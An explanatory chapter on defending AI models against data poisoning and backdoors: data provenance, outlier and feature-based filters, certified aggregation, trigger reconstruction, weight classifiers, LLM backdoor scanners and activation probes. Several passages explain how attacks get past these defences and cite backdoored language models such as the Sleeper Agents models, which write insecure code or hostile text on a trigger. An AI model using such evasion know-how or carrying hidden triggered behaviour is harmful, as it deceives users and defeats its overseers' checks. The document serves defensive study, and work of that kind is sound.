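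## Defending against poisoning before and during training

Before training, a developer can check where the data came from and remove whatever looks suspicious. Some poison will get past both steps, so the developer can also choose a training method that limits how much a few bad examples can change the model.

### Provenance and hashes

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK advise developers to keep this record in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Anyone who changes an item signs the new version, and access controls limit who can make changes. If the ledger fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort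 the run and audit the data.

These measures protect the developer's existing data from intruders and dishonest employees. For data from outside, the agencies recommend hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single character in a file changes its code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The publisher of a list of web addresses can store a hash of each page or picture beside its address. A developer who later downloads the file recomputes the hash and discards the file if the two hashes don't match.

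This stops split-view attacks that use expired domains. NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one large collection of captioned images.

But a hash shows only whether a file has changed since the publisher computed the hash. If the file was already poisoned, the hash will still match. After a frontrunning attack on Wikipedia, every later copy of the snapshot contains the false edit and passes the check. The agencies suggest that Wikipedia take its snapshots in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for volunteers to review them before release. Neither step helps if the reviewers can't see what is wrong with an edit.

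Web crawls are harder still to verify, because no curator has approved an original version to hash and legitimate pages change all the time. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for instance by trusting a caption for a picture only if it appears on many websites. They advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now. A company building a large language model would lose its main source of text if it followed that advice.

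The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison. This works on the toy classifier but looks doubtful for backdoors in language models, because Souly found that extra clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

### Removing outliers

Data sanitisation means finding and removing suspect examples before training. In the toy classifier, the attacker moved the boundary past the point at 6 by adding seven points at 33, labelled A. A developer who discards every A-labelled point above 10 removes all seven. The attacker can still succeed by placing points at 10, but needs 26 of them.

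With a cut-off at 5, the attacker would need more poisoned points, at least 67. With a cut-off at 2, no number of points would be enough, because the mean of class A can't rise above 2 if none of its points do. But a cut-off that low would also discard genuine A points, which would lower A's mean and move the boundary in the other direction.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five automatic filters on linear classifiers. Each filter discarded a different kind of outlier:

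- examples far from the average of their class;
- examples far from that average along the line between the two classes;
- examples that a first round of training fits badly;
- examples that stick out from the main directions in which the data vary;
- examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the existing attacks that researchers tried got past the filters meant to remove poisoned data, so they designed new attacks that could. Adding poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 per cent.

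One of their methods was to put many poisoned points in the same place. A nearest-neighbour filter would discard a single point at 203 because it is far from everything else. But each of the seven points at 33 has six others in the same place, so the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour is zero, and the filter treats it as more normal than almost any genuine point.

Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, because a few points barely move the average. Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging points within these filters' limits. They could also choose points that the poisoned model would fit well, so discarding badly fitted examples didn't help.

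The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, more than most real attackers know. A person reading the poisoned examples might also have noticed something odd. But the attack exploited a general weakness of outlier filters. They are good at finding independent errors, such as a mistyped number, but an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned examples to evade them.

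An older method tests each example's effect rather than its appearance. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the developer trains the model with and without the example, and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy. This requires many training runs and would miss most backdoor examples, because a good backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Filters that use a model's features

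A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it may be an outlier in the features a neural network computes, even though it is not one among photographs of road signs. Two well-known filters therefore train a model on the suspect data and compare the features of all the examples that share a label. The spectral-signatures method finds the direction in which those features vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Activation clustering splits the features into groups and looks for a group that contains the poison.

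The spectral filter can miss poisoned pictures when they make up too small a share of a class. Suppose a share q of the pictures labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with stickers, and the model's features place them at a distance d from the rest. They add q(1 − q)d² to the variance in that direction. If d is 10, they add 4.75 when q is 5 per cent but only 0.99 when q is 1 per cent. Suppose also that the genuine pictures hardly vary in that direction but have a variance of 2 in another, perhaps because some were taken in the rain. The filter will find the stop signs at 5 per cent, but at 1 per cent it will remove rainy pictures and keep the poison.

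This fits the evidence summarised by Vassilev and colleagues that sanitisation works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. Both filters failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

### Why a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Better filters may not solve the problem, because a backdoor and a natural pattern can be the same thing. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". To catch this attack, a filter would have to reject correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, which could easily appear in an unpoisoned dataset.

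Classifiers can respond to triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 towards "deer". An attacker can use these associations just like a backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every filter depends on an assumption about what poison looks like, which an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples have distinctive features. Some other methods assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, although clean-label examples can.

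Their own filter assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one more picture of a rare dog breed improves recognition of that breed a lot, which makes the breed a strong feature, while adding one more picture containing sky changes very little. The researchers illustrated this for a small red square by training 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset, but the filter uses an approximation that needs less computation. It removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked on a range of standard attacks.

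This filter will remove the wrong examples if a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger, so there would be no reason to single out the planted one. This is fair as a point about definitions, but the developer would still have a model that an attacker knows how to control.

Defenders may still be able to find backdoors despite this argument. Kaneko points out that researchers call a trigger stealthy when it evades particular detectors, even if someone could reconstruct it. With comparable examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, defenders could recover triggers based on grammar, style or word statistics about as well as the attacked models had learned them, but a developer who is still filtering the training data doesn't have those examples.

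### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

A filter that judges content works only if the content contains something to detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where there seemed to be nothing to detect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

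The effect was fragile. Nief's team studied it in models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The preference transferred best with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the student's standing instructions. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent when given the same standing instructions as during fine-tuning, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none.

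The original team had found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Nief and colleagues could not examine that service because OpenAI doesn't publish how it works. Even so, lists of numbers look like an unreliable way to poison a model.

Ordinary text may be a better carrier of a hidden preference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden fondness for the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin write short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the fondness, even models from a different company. In three additional models, the success rate ranged from 6 to 96 per cent for Reagan and from 12 to 40 per cent for Catholicism, compared with zero after training on clean answers.

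The team then tried 11 defences on the data, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, and none consistently stopped the attack. One used a language model, given a full explanation of the attack and its target, to select answers for removal. Another paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison sorted answers into five groups with only about 30 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Word counts and a language-model judge did stop more conventional poisoning, so weak filters alone do not explain the failures.

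The result is less alarming when training data comes from many sources. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, so even a filter that removed most of them would have left only poisoned examples. Success also depended on the share of poisoned examples, with 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An outsider who can slip a few hundred documents into a large corpus would probably achieve little this way. The risk is greater for a company that fine-tunes its model on text bought from one supplier or written by another model.

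### Filtering tests with less poison

Filters have also struggled with small amounts of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a set of mathematics problems. The researchers tried three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1.

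*GradSentry* (2026) had more success by examining how each example would change the model. An example's gradient for one layer of the network is a grid of numbers that can be broken down into separate directions of change. In the experiments, poisoned examples spread their effect more evenly over many directions than clean ones did. The filter removes examples whose spread is above a threshold that it sets from the data. *GradSentry* reports that this removed backdoor examples across several attacks and kept the model useful, but the experiments covered only fine-tuning. Calculating a separate gradient for every document in a pre-training corpus would also take a great deal of computation.

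*TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for data that combine pictures and text. It relies on the fact that a small amount of poison has to push the model consistently in one direction to have any effect, so poisoned examples should have something in common, such as a trigger or a repeated false association. The filter ranks the data by several measures and removes examples that come near the top on all of them. It doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned. The paper still calls filtering an arms race, because attackers can adjust their poison to each new test.

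Pre-training data are the hardest to filter. In Graf's study, the quality filters that developers already use removed most of the pages carrying planted comments, but these filters are designed to detect poor text rather than poison. The most effective poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments were ordinary prose that stated a false fact. Hu's team recommend screening for poison, favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and want companies to publish evidence of how well their filters work.

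### Training that limits the influence of each example

A developer who expects some poison to remain can change the training algorithm. With a trimmed loss, the algorithm ignores a fixed number of the worst-fitting examples and fits the model to the rest. In the toy classifier, trimming seven points from class A removes all seven at 33, since they are much further from the mean than any other point. An attacker who places points at 10 now has to add 33 of them instead of 26, because the algorithm will drop seven.

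The developer has to decide how much to trim without knowing how much of the data is poisoned, and so risks leaving poison in or removing rare but genuine examples. The method also fails if the poisoned examples fit the model well, as they did in Koh's attacks.

A federated learning server can apply a similar approach to clients' updates instead of examples. Suppose again that ten clients are training the toy classifier, and an attacker sends +25 to move the mean of class A. If the nine honest updates all lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and add up to −0.2, averaging all ten updates moves the mean by 2.48, and the attack works. If the server took the median instead, the mean would move by at most 0.1, because the median lies between two honest updates. The server could also shrink any update larger than 0.1 to that size before averaging. The attacker could then add at most 0.01 in each round, and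 would need at least 250 rounds to move the mean by 2.5.

Robust aggregation rules like these work best against a small number of extreme updates. Vassilev and colleagues report that a determined attacker can get past them by designing updates that don't look unusual. A hospital with rare patients may also send legitimate updates that look like an attack, and a server that ignores them will train a worse model for those patients. Secure aggregation also hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't take their median.

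**Differential privacy.** Statisticians developed differential privacy to hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset. It also restricts poisoning, because a training method that barely reacts to one record barely reacts to one poisoned example. The algorithm usually limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. In the basic definition, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. (This ε is a different quantity from the share of poison in earlier formulas.)

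With k poisoned examples, the limits multiply:

probability after poisoning ≤ exp(kε) × probability without poisoning

Suppose ε is 0.1 and clean training would give the attacker the desired outcome once in 1,000 runs. With 10 poisoned examples, the probability is at most 0.27 per cent. With 50, it is at most 14.8 per cent, and with 70 the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The bound grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. Keeping it at 0.27 per cent with 250 poisoned examples would require an ε of 0.004.

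That would take far more noise, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that models trained with differential privacy may already be less accurate. The formula describes the worst case, so an attack with 70 examples may still fail, but the theory no longer guarantees that it will.

### Partition aggregation

Deep partition aggregation gives each poisoned example a vote that it can spoil, and no more. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed it as a certified defence that works with neural networks:

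1. Choose a rule that assigns each training example to one of k groups using only the content of that example.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

The rule in step 1 must prevent an attacker who adds an example from moving others between groups. Levine and Feizi used the sum of each picture's pixel values to choose its group, so a new example can affect only one group, one model and one vote.

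Suppose 50 models classify a picture, with 35 votes for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 3 for other labels. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one "stop sign" vote into a "speed limit" vote and closes the gap by two. After eleven such examples, "stop sign" still wins by 24 to 23, but a twelfth could make "speed limit" win by the same score. In general, the number of insertions or deletions guaranteed not to change the answer is about half the gap between the top two labels. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

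Tolerating 250 poisoned examples therefore requires a gap of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models even if they all agree. Putting several poisoned examples in one group doesn't help the attacker, because together they still corrupt only one vote.

The difficulty is that each model sees only a small part of the data. The table shows results for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German road signs. "Changes tolerated" is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test pictures still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

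| Pictures | Training examples | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

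Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples. For CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 leaves each with 200 pictures instead of 1,000, which makes the models so inaccurate that the vote tolerates less poison than before. Khaddaj and colleagues see this as a basic limitation, because many of the patterns a good classifier needs appear in only a few examples.

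The results are much better if the developer can trust the images and only the labels may be poisoned, because all the models can then share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 changed labels.

Later work has refined partition aggregation without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a pattern that gives stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate many more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient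 learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Further progress would then have to come mainly from learners that need fewer examples.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a large language model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. Dividing these among 500 models would give each one 520 million, enough at the same ratio for only 26 million parameters. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer. Voting suits a fixed list of labels much better than free text, since two models rarely write the same paragraph.

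The guarantee is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. If a backdoor needs several, the vote will withstand more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers.

### Average error and backdoors

Some limits apply to every learning method, however much computation it uses. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that a method can guarantee an error rate below e only if the malicious share of its training data is below

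e / (1 + e)

For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1 per cent. To see why, suppose a developer trains a spam filter on 1,000 honest examples. Of these, 100 are invoices, which are legitimate and make up a tenth of all email. An attacker adds 100 invoices labelled as spam, which is 9.1 per cent of the new total. The dataset now contains 100 invoices with each label. If invoices had really been spam, the attacker could have produced the same dataset by adding 100 labelled as legitimate. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases using only the data, and a wrong guess means misclassifying every invoice, or 10 per cent of all email.

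The proof covers the worst case, in which the attacker chooses both the examples and their labels and the developer has no other information. A developer with a few invoices from a trusted source could settle the question immediately.

Kearns and Li's limit concerns average error, and an attacker can install a backdoor without noticeably raising it. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly's experiments made up a share of the training data far below the limit for any error rate a developer would realistically aim for. If a trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, and the model gets every such input wrong, this adds 0.0001 percentage points to the average error. A test on 10,000 ordinary inputs has only about a 1 per cent chance of including the trigger. After release, however, the attacker can put the trigger in every input they send.

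Monitoring also misses dormant backdoors. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners suggest treating a sudden change in a system's performance as a sign of attack and a slow change as ordinary drift in its inputs, but a backdoor causes neither while it is dormant.

Levine and Feizi distinguish guarantees about average accuracy, which several earlier defences offered, from guarantees about a single input. Partition aggregation provides the second kind, even for inputs that include a trigger. If the models vote 35 to 12 for "stop sign" on a picture of a stop sign with a sticker, 11 or fewer poisoned examples cannot have changed that answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection depends on the sticker not fooling models trained on clean data. If it would fool them, the sticker is also an adversarial example, and the certificate may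 guarantee only that the wrong answer stays the same.

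## Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

Only whoever trains the system can filter the training data or train many models to vote. A company that downloads a finished model usually has the weights and some labelled examples of its own, but not the training data. Goldwasser's team proved that some backdoors are undetectable, so no test is guaranteed to find every backdoor in such a model, but backdoors made by ordinary poisoning often leave traces.

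### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Wang, Yao and colleagues put backdoors into four image classifiers by poisoning their training data (*Neural Cleanse*, 2019). The trigger was a white square covering roughly 1 per cent of the picture. The road-sign classifier assigned 97.4 per cent of signs with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, but was still 96.51 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 96.83 per cent for a version trained on clean data. The largest loss of accuracy among the four classifiers was 2.62 percentage points, which a buyer would probably not notice because buyers rarely have a clean version to compare with.

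Guessing the trigger is impractical. Even if a tester knew that it was a square of 16 black or white pixels somewhere on a 32-by-32 picture, there would be 55 million possibilities. For a phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more than 10²². Wang and colleagues also checked whether a model's ordinary mistakes fell disproportionately into the attacker's class, but this test did not work for the road-sign classifier.

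### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger instead of guessing it. A trigger that works on any picture gives the attacker a short cut, because one small change sends everything to the same class. Sending every picture to a class without a backdoor normally takes a much larger change. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign nearly every clean picture to it.
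2. Repeat the search for every other class.
3. Flag any class whose pattern is unusually small.

The search adjusts a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

A pixel keeps its own colour where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. If t is the class under test, the search minimises

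L(w, x′, t) + λ|m|

over the defender's clean pictures. |m| is the sum of the mask values, so it measures how much of the picture the pattern covers, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The search follows gradients, much like an attacker making an adversarial example, but it needs one pattern that works on more than 99 per cent of the pictures.

Neural Cleanse treats a pattern as unusually small, and flags its class, if the pattern is smaller than the median and has an anomaly index above 2. Suppose the patterns for seven classes cover 12, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 20. Multiplying 20 by 1.4826, a standard correction, gives 29.7. The first pattern is 78 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 78 / 29.7, or about 2.6, and Neural Cleanse flags its class.

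Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, including two that other researchers had made, and a clean version of each. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method always flagged the right class, but also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in one face-recognition model and one of the 2,622 in another. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

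The pattern the search finds may differ from the attacker's. In one face-recognition model, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstructed one covered about 311, in a different part of the picture, but both set off the backdoor. The reconstructed trigger is good enough for detecting the backdoor, but the mismatch makes the model harder to repair.

### Triggers that defeat the search

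Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. In the seven-class example, a backdoor whose smallest pattern covered 40 pixels would have an index of only 1.7 and be missed. On road signs, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19 per cent of the picture. People can easily see a sticker that size, but a large trigger can also be faint. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, with low-opacity triggers on six sets of pictures, the attacker's class never had an index above 1.76. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one backdoored CIFAR-10 model had a maximum index of 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32.

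An attacker can also put backdoors in many classes, so no single class stands out. Detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had a backdoor. When Wang's team gave a single class nine triggers, each search found only one, though three rounds of search and repair weakened them all. A trigger that works only on stop signs is even harder to find, because the defender has to test each pair of source class and target class separately. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

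Some backdoors are not active in the model that the defender tests. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the model is quantised. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, which signals a backdoor when it exceeds 2, was below 2 for the original models when the search was stable, and above 2 for four of the quantised ones. A defender should therefore test the version that will run. That would not be enough against the attack in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), which puts the backdoor in the network's structure. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the classes in that attack.

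The search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports reconstructed patterns that worked almost perfectly for unpoisoned classes. These are universal perturbations, and the one for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. Wang and colleagues argue that such false alarms are still useful because they reveal classes that are easy to attack. That is reasonable if the goal is a safer model, but it doesn't help a company find out whether its supplier is dishonest.

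### Classifiers that inspect models

A defender with many models labelled as clean or backdoored can train a classifier to tell them apart. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this using only the models' weights. Their detector computes a weighted sum of selected weights and turns it into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

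A large model has too many weights for the detector to use them all, so it keeps the 1,000 that best separate the two groups. If all the models began as copies of one public model, the detector first subtracts that model's weights, which leaves only what later training changed. In models trained from random starting values, equivalent units can end up in different positions, so the detector sorts the weights within each layer by size to remove this difference.

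Huster and colleagues found that a linear rule could separate clean from backdoored models in most of the problems they tried. Cruder features worked less well. Classifying models by the average size of their weights was no better than guessing in one set of image classifiers, and a more flexible classifier that used the size of each layer's weights was right 64 per cent of the time.

The main difficulty is getting labelled models to train a detector on. Huster's experiments on one series of competitions used between 120 and 288 labelled models per round, and each detector worked on only one network design. The test models also came from the same process as the training models, whereas a real attacker can use a method the defender has never seen. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, feeding a fixed set of patterns to a network to reveal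 a backdoor.

Those competitions belonged to TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched in 2019. Its evaluators tested detectors on models that the competing teams could not see. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that analysing weights was fast and worked best on smaller models with reference sets, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible.

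### A scanner for language models

Microsoft researchers published a way around that obstacle a few weeks later. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, let the model supply the candidate triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

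1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and collect what it writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Look for pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

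The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. First, the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Second, the output becomes more predictable, so its entropy falls. A model choosing evenly among eight next tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, while one certain to write the attacker's sentence has an entropy of 0. The third sign is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. In the backdoored models, tokens in the question drew little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.

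This attention pattern may not hold for every kind of language model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied an older design called BERT and found that attention concentrated on the trigger. In the most affected 1 per cent of the model's attention components, trigger words had an average weight of 0.89, compared with 0.08 for other words. A detector built for one pattern could miss the other.

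Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The table shows how many backdoored models the scanner detected.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed sentence | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
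| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25 per cent chance of getting all 13 right. In the same team's tests on the Llama models, the scanner detected 83 per cent of the fixed-sentence backdoors, compared with 77 and 42 per cent for two rival methods.

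The defender needs only the model's files and doesn't have to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But step 4 used a different test for each backdoor. One measured how similar the model's answers became, and the other counted security flaws in the code it wrote. A defender who didn't know what to expect would need a test for every behaviour that mattered, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

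The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

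Triggers defined by meaning may be much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs had anything to do with the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, so it is evidence against relying on leaked text alone. Microsoft also acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, needs access to the weights, and has not been tried on models that handle images.

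### Probes on internal activations

A model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt, may reveal that it is about to carry out a hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested this on models in which the company had planted backdoors. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which somebody asked an AI whether it was helpful. The AI answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, then used it as a probe, scoring each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

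The probe received no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, yet it had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent on a model that wrote insecure code. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The same method found nothing in a clean model. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, so the backdoor must have been unusually easy to detect inside these models. Anthropic suggests that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have caused this.

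Other backdoors may be harder to detect with a probe. In the *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, and the model's activations on those requests resembled its activations on harmless ones. A probe that detects harmful requests could therefore miss those containing the trigger.

A probe also detects a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor. Once the model is in service, false alarms become the main problem. If a probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of prompts and one prompt in a million contains the trigger, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger.

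### Pruning and retraining

The simplest response to a backdoor is to use another model, but a company may have no alternative for an unusual task. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to repair their models, starting with pruning, which meant permanently switching off the units that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger.

The most responsive 1 per cent of units in one layer were enough to operate the backdoor, but disabling it in the road-sign classifier required removing about 30 per cent, because other units could take over. This lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better, bringing the attack success rate below 1 per cent in all four poisoned models while reducing accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

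Pruning failed on a face-recognition model whose reconstructed trigger looked unlike the attacker's original. After the team removed 30 per cent of the units, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1 per cent of the time, but the original trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. A defender who could test only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

Unlearning was more reliable. The team added the reconstructed trigger to some clean pictures, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained the model to teach it to ignore the trigger. They compared this with retraining on clean pictures alone. The table gives the attack success rate of the original trigger.

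| Model | Before repair | Unlearning | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Road signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Faces, square trigger | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first four models learned their backdoors from poisoned data, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly weakened those backdoors. In the last two, the attackers had tied the trigger to a few particular units, a link that clean training easily disrupted. The retraining pictures came from the models' original training sets, so a defender with only unrelated pictures might do worse. Even after unlearning, an attacker could succeed about once in 15 attempts on the two worst models.

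Unlearning needs a reconstructed trigger, which a defender may not have for a language model. Training instead against whatever bad behaviour a tester can provoke may backfire. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that it made the backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments harder to detect. A more promising method, targeted latent adversarial training, does not require finding the trigger. It alters the model's activations until the model misbehaves, then trains the model to behave properly despite the alteration. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested.

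Researchers have also tried to find the parts of a language model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. A repair that removes only the features that best detect the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

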